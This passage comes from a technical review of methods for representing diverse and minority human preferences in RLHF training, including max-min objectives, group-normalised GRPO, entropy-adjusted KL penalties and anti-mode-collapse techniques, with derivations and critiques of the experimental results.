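The gap is how much worse group u does under the pooled policy than under a policy trained for that group alone. η_u is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. D is a limit on the size of the features that the reward model uses, λ reflects how varied those features are, and L is a limit on how quickly log probabilities can change. The bound is higher for smaller groups and for groups with unusual preferences.

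The last step of the proof substitutes an inequality into a squared distance but mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η_u) unsquared. The correct factor is ε²(1 − η_u)², which is smaller because ε and 1 − η_u are both below 1. For a group with a 20% share and an ε of 0.5, the published bound is 2.5 times the correct one. The corrected bound is still higher for smaller and more distinctive groups.

The bound is also of little use for estimating the size of the problem. L is the reciprocal of the lowest probability that the policy gives any response. That probability is tiny for texts of ordinary length, so L is very large. The guaranteed gap could therefore be very close to zero, even though Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result.

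Their algorithm first uses expectation-maximisation to sort the annotators into groups and train a reward model for each. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate each group's average reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to increase that group's reward, minus the KL penalty.

In the example with A, B and C, a policy that mostly gave A would leave the minority worst off, so the next update would favour B most and C somewhat. Once the majority became worst off, an update would favour A most and C somewhat. Over one update for each group, the scores that drive training add up to 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so the policy gradually shifts towards C. A group's influence depends on how often it is the worst off, not on its size.

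The algorithm compares averages over all prompts, so a group's gains on one topic can offset its losses on another. A policy that always gave the majority's preferred answer on abortion and the minority's on gun control could give both groups the same average, even though each group would never get an answer it liked on one of the two topics.

### What the MaxMin-RLHF experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated annotators favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment tested whether training could recover a neglected preference, but not how it would handle preferences that conflict.

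The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following one of two opposite instructions. In one pair of instructions, half the annotators wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other half wanted ones that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The other pairs set concise answers against thorough ones, and friendly answers against unfriendly ones.

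The researchers first trained single reward models on different mixtures of data from the pupil and PhD groups, then measured how often each model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a 10:1 mixture, the reward model was less accurate than a coin toss for the minority, because it had learned the opposite of what they wanted. Average accuracy would not show this. Weighted by group size, the last row averages 69%, almost exactly the same as for the even mixture.

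The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The next table gives the win rate for the second group in each pair, which was the minority in the uneven mixtures.

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level answers | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Thorough answers | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
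| Unfriendly answers | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 models by an average of 12 points, but the comparison is unfair. According to the experimental setup, its reward models were trained on evenly mixed groups, while most of the single-reward baselines were trained on skewed data. Its average advantage over the baseline trained on an even mixture is only about 4 points, and most of that comes from the PhD group. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

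The first group in each pair also did 1 to 2 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the even baseline, so there is no sign that helping one group hurt the other. But the researchers did not train a policy on the plain average of the same two reward models, and without that comparison their results cannot show whether the improvement came from the max-min rule or from having separate reward models.

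The groups were also unusually easy to find, because the researchers knew there were two and every simulated annotator followed one of two opposite instructions. The algorithm had sorted all the annotators correctly by the fourth round. GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so no people with these preferences were asked which answers they liked.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups came close to parity only once the minority's share reached about 20%. Below that, the minority's scores got worse as its share shrank.

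This is probably because the minority's reward model is trained only on the minority's comparisons. Its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a 5% group has about twice the error of a 20% group in the same dataset. Max-min training then optimises the policy heavily for a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose training part of the reward model on data from everyone. A shared layer identifies qualities that matter across the population, and each group has its own small set of weights on those qualities. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. It should help most where the minority values the same qualities as everyone else but in different proportions. It should help less with a quality that only the minority cares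 about, because that quality would still appear in few comparisons.

### Objections to max-min

Because max-min ignores group size, a tiny group with extreme preferences can have a large effect. Suppose the example has a third group, making up 1% of the population, whose members score A, B and C at 0 and a new response, D, at 1. Everybody else scores D at 0. The max-min policy now gives C 62.5% of the time and D, which only the 1% group values, 37.5% of the time. Everyone's average score falls to 0.375.

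A developer could respond by setting a minimum size for protected groups, much as Stray and colleagues do for positions in an answer, or by excluding groups whose demands are harmful. Both are reasonable, but the rule would then protect only the worst off among the groups the developer has accepted.

When training optimises for the worst-off group, it can get stuck on a group that scores every response equally low. No update can help that group, so it is always the worst off and training stops responding to anyone else. Minimising regret avoids this, because the group's regret is zero whichever response the policy gives.

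Max-min doesn't protect groups that nobody has identified. Suppose the 20% group in the example consists of 15% of the population who score C at 0.8 and 5% who score it at 0. The group's average is still 0.6, so max-min still picks C. Using smaller groups would reveal this disagreement but leave less data for each reward model. Max-min therefore depends heavily on the earlier stage that finds the groups.

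Max-min can also lower the majority's scores by much more than it raises the minority's. In the original example, moving from A to C lowers the score of each member of the majority by 0.4 and raises that of each member of the minority by 0.6, which many people would accept. But suppose A and C were the only responses, and A scored 1 with the majority and 0.5 with the minority, while C scored 0.51 with both. Max-min would still choose C, lowering the score of each member of the majority by 0.49 to raise that of each member of the minority by 0.01.

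Strict priority for the worst off prevents small gains to many people from outweighing a serious loss to a few. That is a good reason to use it when the worst-off group faces serious harm, but a much weaker one in this case, where the minority is already reasonably satisfied. A softer rule can distinguish the two situations.

### Between the average and the minimum

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, build on a family of rules that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. With N equally weighted groups and scores r₁ to r_N, the combined score is

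$$\text{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

This becomes the average as α approaches 0 and approaches the lowest score as α becomes more negative. With 80/20 weights instead of equal ones, A still scores higher than C in the original example when α is −1 (0.70 to 0.60), but C scores slightly higher when α is −2 (0.60 to 0.59). In the lopsided example, where C would help the minority by only 0.01, A scores higher when α is −2. The rule therefore allows a moderate loss to help a minority that has nothing, but not a large loss to help one that is already doing nearly as well as it could.

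Srewa and colleagues replace α, which someone has to choose, with weights that change during training. They keep a running average of each group's rewards and give more weight to groups with lower averages. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives them weights of about 12% and 88%. The formula never reduces a group's weight to zero, unlike max-min, which they warn can stall learning by ignoring all but the worst-off group.

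They tested the method on two opinion surveys, one comparing countries and the other comparing demographic groups in the United States. The policy models, which had 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters, had to predict the distribution of each group's answers. The adaptive weights improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with a plain average. In most settings, they also produced better overall scores than always using the minimum score.

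The plain average in these tests weighted every group equally, whatever its size, so it gave small groups more weight than an average over people would. In the example with A, B and C, equal weights would already favour C over A, by 0.6 to 0.5. The scores measured how closely the policy matched another model's prediction of each group's survey answers. They therefore shared a range from 0 to 1, which avoids much of the scale problem, but they do not measure how satisfied anyone would be with a written answer.

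### Judging a response by what the group usually gets

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, deal with differences in scale inside the training algorithm. They modify GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that generates a batch of responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch average. Their version, P-GRPO, compares each response with the past rewards of the user's preference group:

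$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

P-GRPO evaluates a response using its reward, R, and the average, μ_p, and standard deviation, σ_p, of all the rewards seen so far for group p. Suppose a group's rewards average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and four new responses score 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary GRPO would discourage the first two because they are below the batch average of 0.45. P-GRPO would reinforce all four because they are above the group's average.

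In P-GRPO, doubling a group's rewards or adding a constant to them would not affect training once the running statistics had adjusted. The normalization is still a convention, since it treats one standard deviation as equally important for every group. Ordinary GRPO is also unaffected by these changes when each batch belongs to one user, so P-GRPO differs mainly in using statistics from a longer history of each group's rewards.

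In the main test, Qwen3-8B, an open model, had to predict which film a user would watch next. The researchers clustered users by their profiles and measured overall accuracy and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with separate averages for each cluster in a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
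| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO raised accuracy by nearly 4 points but reduced the gap by only about 1. Another test in the paper, with four films to choose from, gives 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Variational preference learning had a large gap even though its overall accuracy was almost as high as P-GRPO's, which shows that overall accuracy alone is not enough to judge a method.

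P-GRPO's advantage depended on how users were clustered, and it disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random. More clusters generally improved accuracy, and the gap was smallest with around 20. Performance declined with very large numbers of clusters because some had too few examples.

P-GRPO also did better on most measures at writing book reviews and describing the next song a user would play, though some gains were tiny. On book reviews with Qwen3-8B, similarity in meaning to a real review rose only from 0.527 to 0.530. All these tasks have a recorded choice or text to match, and the model can give each user a different answer. The results show that group-specific baselines can help with personalisation, but the tasks do not test how to choose one answer when users disagree about values.

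### The limits of a single policy

In the example with A, B and C, no single policy can give the two groups a total of more than 1.2, however the reward models are combined, whereas separate policies give them 2. To do better, the system has to learn something about the user or find a better response than C.

Sometimes one policy is still the right choice. Shirali and colleagues note that a system may be unable to tell which group a user belongs to, and that a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preferences. For such cases, they recommend maximising the average reward across people. This can protect a minority with strong preferences, as in the college-aid example, where mentioning the Pell Grant had the higher average benefit even though it lost the vote.

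Anonymous comparisons do not reliably show which response has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for a simple case, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to a much wider range of assumptions about how people choose.

Knowing that the same person made two of the choices helps, because it allows a rough estimate of how much people differ. A much richer dataset, in which someone from every group judges every pair, would allow an exact solution. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model and votes independently, the odds that all groups prefer y₁ rather than all preferring y₂ are

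$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y_1)}{P(\text{all prefer } y_2)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \big[r_u(y_1)-r_u(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

The sum is the average gap multiplied by the number of groups, so unanimous votes alone are enough to recover the average. But Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the policy directly from such votes and is guaranteed to find the right answer must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging them avoids discarding these pairs, which is a good argument for viewpoint ensembles even when the goal is a single policy.

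The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But to get unanimous labels, they repeatedly sampled the groups' votes on each pair until the votes were unanimous, so the new method used more votes per pair than DPO did.

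Separate policies also have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce users' existing views and make targeted misinformation easier. It can also put people in groups that do not fit them. They recommend letting users see and change their group or opt out altogether.

These experiments used research models and do not show that any developer has used max-min or a similar rule in a deployed assistant. Wang and colleagues work at Apple, but their paper describes tests on public and synthetic datasets. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites two personalisation features that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT, custom instructions in 2023 and memory in 2024. Features like these can adapt a model's answers by giving it information about the user, without a separate reward model for each group, so they are not evidence that OpenAI trains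 with any of the four rules.

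## Training objectives that keep several favoured answers

With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, ordinary training turns an 80/20 vote into a policy that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Giving each group its own policy avoids this, but requires knowing which people prefer which answers. Several newer methods keep a single reward model and policy but change the training objective.

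### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty does two jobs, which we can separate by writing out its logarithm:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

The first term rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The second rewards it for keeping to responses that are likely under the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight, in a method they call *Soft Preference Learning*:

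$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus. H(π, π_ref) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, so β now controls only how closely the policy follows the reference. Setting α equal to β recovers the ordinary objective.

The best policy follows from the same steps as before. Putting everything under one logarithm gives

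$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}}\right]$$

which is largest when π is proportional to the denominator. For two responses, with a vote share of p for y₁,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The vote odds are now raised to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. When α is 1, this leaves the vote odds unchanged, and if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the policy's probabilities equal the vote shares. The next table shows the more popular response's probability for such a reference policy.

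| Annotators' split | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 60% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 60/40 | 98% | 88% | 69% | 60% |
| 80/20 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

An uneven reference policy still affects the result at α = 1, but its odds are raised to the power of β, which moves them closer to even when β is small. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators prefer a response that the reference policy disfavours by 99 to 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives that response 72% of the probability, compared with 4% under ordinary training with a beta of 1.

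### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues had already reached the case where α is 1 and β is 0 by asking which penalty would make the policy match the reward model's predicted preferences. Let R(π) be an unknown term added to each response's reward. At the best policy, no small shift of probability between responses can help, which requires r + R(π) + πR′(π) to be the same for every response. Matching the predicted preferences requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Combining the two gives

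$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi) = -\log\pi + \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The left side of the first equation is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating it gives the second. The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they can be dropped. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1.

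Used on its own, this objective produced gibberish. *Perplexity*, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. For Llama-2-7B it rose only from 5.48 to 7.15. The cause is probably the number of possible texts. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten fragments, nearly all of them meaningless. Without a reference policy to rule them out, one sensible response would have to score about 108 points above the typical string to be as likely as all the strings combined.

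Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore set a threshold on a response's reference probability. Above it, the penalty is log π(y), as in pure preference matching, and below it, the penalty is an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1. This suppresses nonsense, but also any view that the reference policy seldom expresses. Suppose annotators like two responses equally, the reference probabilities are 50% and 5%, and the threshold is 10%. The rarer response then gets about 5% of the pair's combined probability, compared with 9% under ordinary training with a KL weight of 1.

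They tested this conditional version on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For pairs of responses, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the split the reward model predicted. The table shows the settings behind their main claims, improvements of 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

| Model and training | Divergence from reward model | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
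|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary (β = 1) | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary (β = 0.1) | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The two claims come from different values of beta. Swapping the values gives improvements of 13% for Llama and 24% for OPT. The researchers also used beta in an unusual way, dividing the reward model's scores by it before treating the results as the preferences to match. If the original scores already reflected the votes, a beta of 0.1 would amplify the majority's preference before matching began.

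Even in the best result, the policy is far from matching the preferences the reward model predicts. For comparison, if a reward model predicts an even split and the policy always gives the same response, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. Responses also became about twice as long, and entropy fell even though the method relies on an entropy bonus. Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest that the conditional version may concentrate the policy on responses above the threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5. No response of ordinary length has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the threshold to each fragment of text, which their theorem does not cover.

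### What Soft Preference Learning was tested at

Slocum and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same Anthropic dataset, using a version of DPO with two separate weights, α and β. They kept β at 0.1 and varied the ratio α/β, which they call a *global temperature*. Under their theory, α = 1 gives proportional representation, which here means a ratio of 10. The next table converts their ratios into the majority's share for an even reference.

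| α/β | α | Majority's share on an 80/20 vote | On a 60/40 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 98% |
| 1.2 (highest in the maths tables) | 0.12 | 99.999% | 97% |
| 2 (story and political examples) | 0.2 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 97% | 73% |
| 11 (highest in the chat tests) | 1.1 | 78% | 59% |

So if the model used to illustrate the method's benefits reached its optimum, it would still give the answer favoured by an 80% majority 99.9% of the time. At that setting, the method noticeably widens the range of answers only when the vote is fairly close.

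The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution for each word fragment separately. If each fragment then has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a response of 200 fragments has an 87% chance of containing some. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses and preserves their ranking, so the most likely response under DPO remains the most likely.

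The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a raised temperature by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off on all nine plots. On six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried. In 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, ordinary DPO often reused the same name, and raising the temperature to 1.4 introduced many strings that were not words. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 gave similar variety with far fewer errors.

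Quality still declined at high ratios, though the text never became mostly nonsensical. The decline probably occurred because the formula raises the reference probability to the power β/α, so at a ratio of 11 a string with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁵ is treated as if its probability were 10⁻⁵. Raising β along with α would restore the protection against nonsense but would also bring back the reference policy's influence over which opinions appear. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best somewhere between ordinary training and proportional representation.

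### Could some amplification be useful?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that annotators' mistakes may also explain the loss of quality. If a split is due to random error, overweighting the majority removes the error, much as a majority vote does. They cite evidence that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset, and earlier work that attributes much of this disagreement to chance.

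In the earlier example, everybody prefers coffee to tea, but slips produce a 90/10 vote. A policy trained with α = 1 would then recommend tea one time in ten, although nobody wants it. With α = 0.5, it would do so about 1% of the time. But if 10% of people really do prefer tea, the policy would still recommend it only about 1% of the time, because the objective depends only on the vote.

The argument also supports much less amplification than the usual settings produce. If slips turn a true 80/20 split into a 74/26 vote, an α of about 0.75 restores the split, while an α of 0.2 would raise the majority's share to 99.5%. Even if one choice in five were a slip, the right α would be about 0.54. It would be better to estimate the error rate from repeat questions and correct the votes than to use α for both purposes.

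### Forward and reverse KL

Some researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The ordinary penalty is the *reverse KL*, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is small when the policy stops giving a response altogether. The *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes infinite if the policy never gives a response that the reference sometimes gives.

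*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL puts it between them. If the peaks are at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the forward fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest where the target has almost no probability. This is why people call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

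GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this picture transfers poorly to language models. Unlike a bell curve, a flexible model can have two peaks, so it can match a two-peaked target by minimising either divergence. In preference training, the penalty also helps to define the target. If that target has only one peak, a policy that matches it perfectly will have only one peak too.

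With a forward penalty, they show that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is the number above the highest score that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to an 80/20 vote with an even reference.

| β | Majority's share, reverse KL | Majority's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 96.5% |
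| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 99.6% |

As beta falls, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to beta under forward KL, but exponentially under reverse KL. At a beta of 0.1, the minority keeps 3.5% under forward KL and about one in a million under reverse KL. Even 3.5% is far below its 20% share of the vote, and no fixed beta would reproduce the vote shares for every split. An early version of the paper says that keeping several peaks depends mainly on beta, the rewards and the reference policy, rather than on the type of KL. The abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious and says that the type of penalty also shapes the target.

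Xiao, Li and colleagues prove a related result for *f-divergences*, a family that includes both directions of KL. With any of them, the best policy still contains the reference policy as a factor, so views that are rare in the reference policy's outputs remain at a disadvantage. With an even reference and a beta of 1, only reverse KL reproduces the votes, which is why the forward column starts at 76%.

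Experiments with forward KL have mostly measured quality. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for training a small model on maths, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL made training steadier but led to lower final scores, although the penalty in that test compared the policy with an earlier version of itself, not with the original reference. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies DPO to be more mode-seeking to improve performance. None of these comparisons counted how often a minority's preferred answer appeared, so forward KL could have helped minorities while lowering average quality without anyone noticing.

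### Making every good answer equally likely

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the rewards so that the target has several peaks. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that pass, it picks as an anchor, z, the one with the highest reference probability. Every passing response y then gets a new reward:

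$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

A response that is rarer under the reference policy gets a larger bonus, which exactly offsets its lower probability. In the formula for the best policy, π_ref(y)e^{r̄(y)/β} therefore has the same value for every response above the threshold, so all of them are equally likely.

MARA suits tasks with several correct answers. In one experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-3B was told to choose at random between writing a 1 and a 2, and received a reward for either. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the training runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually the 1 it already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

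They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.62 after the forward-KL version of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a second reward model, 1.60 compared with 1.32. But on a measure of diversity of meaning, MARA scored 0.193, the same as GRPO and below the original model's 0.220.

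MARA gives equal probability to the answers that pass its threshold, rather than probability in proportion to their support. If both sides of an 80/20 vote pass, each gets half of the answers, but if only the majority's response passes, the minority's nearly vanishes. In the creative task, the researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. A pooled reward gives minority answers lower scores, so such a threshold would tend to exclude them. MARA also equalises probability across individual texts, so an opinion with more acceptable phrasings gets more probability.

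### Rewarding rare answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to maximising average reward. In their simplified model, training raises an answer's underlying score at a rate equal to its current probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The more common of two equally good answers therefore keeps increasing its lead as long as worse answers still have probability to lose.

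Their solution, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by its probability. This cancels the extra weight on common answers, and training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. The method estimates the probability from how often an answer appears in a batch. If an answer with a reward of 1 makes up six of eight samples, its scaled reward is about 1.3, while an equally good answer that appears once gets 8.

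Their claim that collapse is inevitable under any regularisation is too strong. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, the best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The feedback loop can still explain why training without an effective penalty narrows a policy.

On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO converged on one region. The scaled version found all four, and its distance from the intended distribution was about a tenth as large (0.003 against 0.028). With four dimensions and sixteen regions, its distance was only about 30% smaller than ordinary GRPO's. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse, with equal or better performance, on molecule design and on reasoning tasks that have several valid hypotheses.

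Applying the method to human preferences takes more care because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. An 80/20 vote fits scores of 1.39 and 0, which would give the majority's answer all the probability, but it equally fits scores of 2.39 and 1, which would give that answer 70%. Using e^r as the reward, where r is the score, removes the ambiguity and gives 80%, the same target as preference matching. Somebody would also have to decide which texts count as the same answer, which is much harder for opinions than for numbers on a grid.

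### Matching a batch

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute collapse to reverse KL and try to approximate forward KL instead. They can't compute forward KL exactly because that would require sampling from the ideal distribution, which isn't possible. Their method, *Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization*, gives each response in a sampled batch a target share proportional to e^{r/α}, where r is the response's reward and α is a temperature. It then adds the average squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares to the ordinary GRPO loss.

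This changes both the target and the divergence. By their own account, the target of GRPO without an entropy term is a single best response, and forward KL towards such a target would collapse too. Some or all of the benefit may therefore come from the more spread-out target.

The method would not reproduce vote shares in its present form, because it calculates the policy's shares from the average log probability per word fragment, to stop long responses from looking improbable. Suppose two responses of 100 fragments each have target shares of 80% and 20%. To match those shares, their average log probabilities must differ by log 4. Their total log probabilities then differ by 100 times as much, so the policy would give the first response 4¹⁰⁰ times as often as the second. Li and colleagues claim that a perfect match would make sampling proportional to e^{r/α}, but they don't account for the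 averaging. Equally good responses of equal length would still be equally likely, which is closer to what their experiments needed.

Those experiments used optimisation puzzles with many valid solutions of varying quality. The new method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the puzzles were presented as images, the new method scored 43.1% and GRPO scored 38.4%. Performance on mathematical reasoning improved by 2%.

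### When the policy cannot hold several peaks

A better target does not help if the policy cannot represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* identified this problem in tasks where responses are either valid or invalid.

Suppose a model writes a two-word answer in which "coffee beans" and "tea leaves" are valid, and "coffee leaves" and "tea beans" are not. A valid answer earns 1 and an invalid one 0, and the reference policy gives all four combinations equal probability. When beta is small, a flexible policy would give each valid answer about half the time. A policy that has to choose the two words independently would make half its answers invalid if it picked each word at random, but none if it always said "coffee beans". At a beta of 0.1, the best such policy gives the same valid answer more than 99.9% of the time.

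Forward KL does not fix this policy. If the policy must choose each word independently, the closest it can get to an even mixture of the two valid answers, as measured by forward KL, is to pick each word at random. It would then produce both valid answers, but half of its output would be nonsense. A larger beta has a similar effect.

Real language models choose each word based on the previous ones, so they could learn this example easily. We don't yet know how much their limits matter for long answers. GX-Chen and colleagues treat the models as flexible enough to match a complex target, while the binary-rewards paper shows what happens when they are not. Training longer towards a diverse target could distinguish the two explanations. It should restore the missing answers if the target is at fault, but not if the policy is too limited.

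### Correct answers and people's opinions

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tasks in which a computer can check the answer.

| Method | Tests with checkable answers | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | None | Closeness to a reward model's predicted split |
| Soft Preference Learning | Maths, multiple-choice facts | Chat, stories, spread of political stances |
| MARA | Writing 1 or 2 | Creative questions, molecule design |
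| Inverse probability scaling | Grid, sets of valid hypotheses | Molecule design |
| Distribution matching | Optimisation puzzles, maths | None |

Variety can help in checkable tasks because only one attempt has to succeed. Slocum and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at each maths problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. With 128 attempts at the hard problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, ordinary DPO solved 48.8%, compared with 58.3% for a ratio of 1.1 and 43.1% for a ratio of 1.2. With a single attempt at these problems, DPO was slightly ahead of the 1.1 ratio, at 1.4% against 1.2%. DPO also did better than the 1.1 ratio on medium problems with 128 attempts (85.3% against 81.1%).

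Wrong attempts do little harm when a checker can discard them. Opinions have no such checker, and each user usually sees one answer, so it matters how often each view appears. A method can find a rare solution by trying many unusual approaches and still not represent any minority's views correctly.

Soft Preference Learning also improved *calibration* on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the model's confidence better matched its accuracy. However, a model that is well calibrated about facts can still misjudge how many people hold an opinion.

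The test closest to human opinion used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 60 political statements. Slocum and colleagues drew 32 responses to each statement, and a language model rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. At a ratio of 2, the ratings for the same statement varied more than under ordinary DPO, and the text stayed coherent. But they did not compare the ratings with any population's views, so it is unclear whether the added variety brought the model closer to public opinion or further from it.

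### The peaks that a pooled reward has already lost

Every method here takes its rewards as given, so it can preserve only the differences in preference that the reward model still contains. The derivation for α = 1 guarantees that the model produces responses in proportion to their vote shares when there are two responses. With more than two, Slocum and colleagues must assume that a single set of scores explains every comparison, which can easily be false when the population includes groups with different tastes.

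In the earlier example, 80% of people like response A best, 20% like B best, and both groups rank the compromise C second. A beats both B and C by 80 to 20, and C beats B by the same margin. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A about 0.97 above C, and C the same distance above B.

| Response | People who like it best | Policy trained on the pooled reward, α = 1 and even reference | Sampling from a policy for each group |
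|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 25% | 0% |

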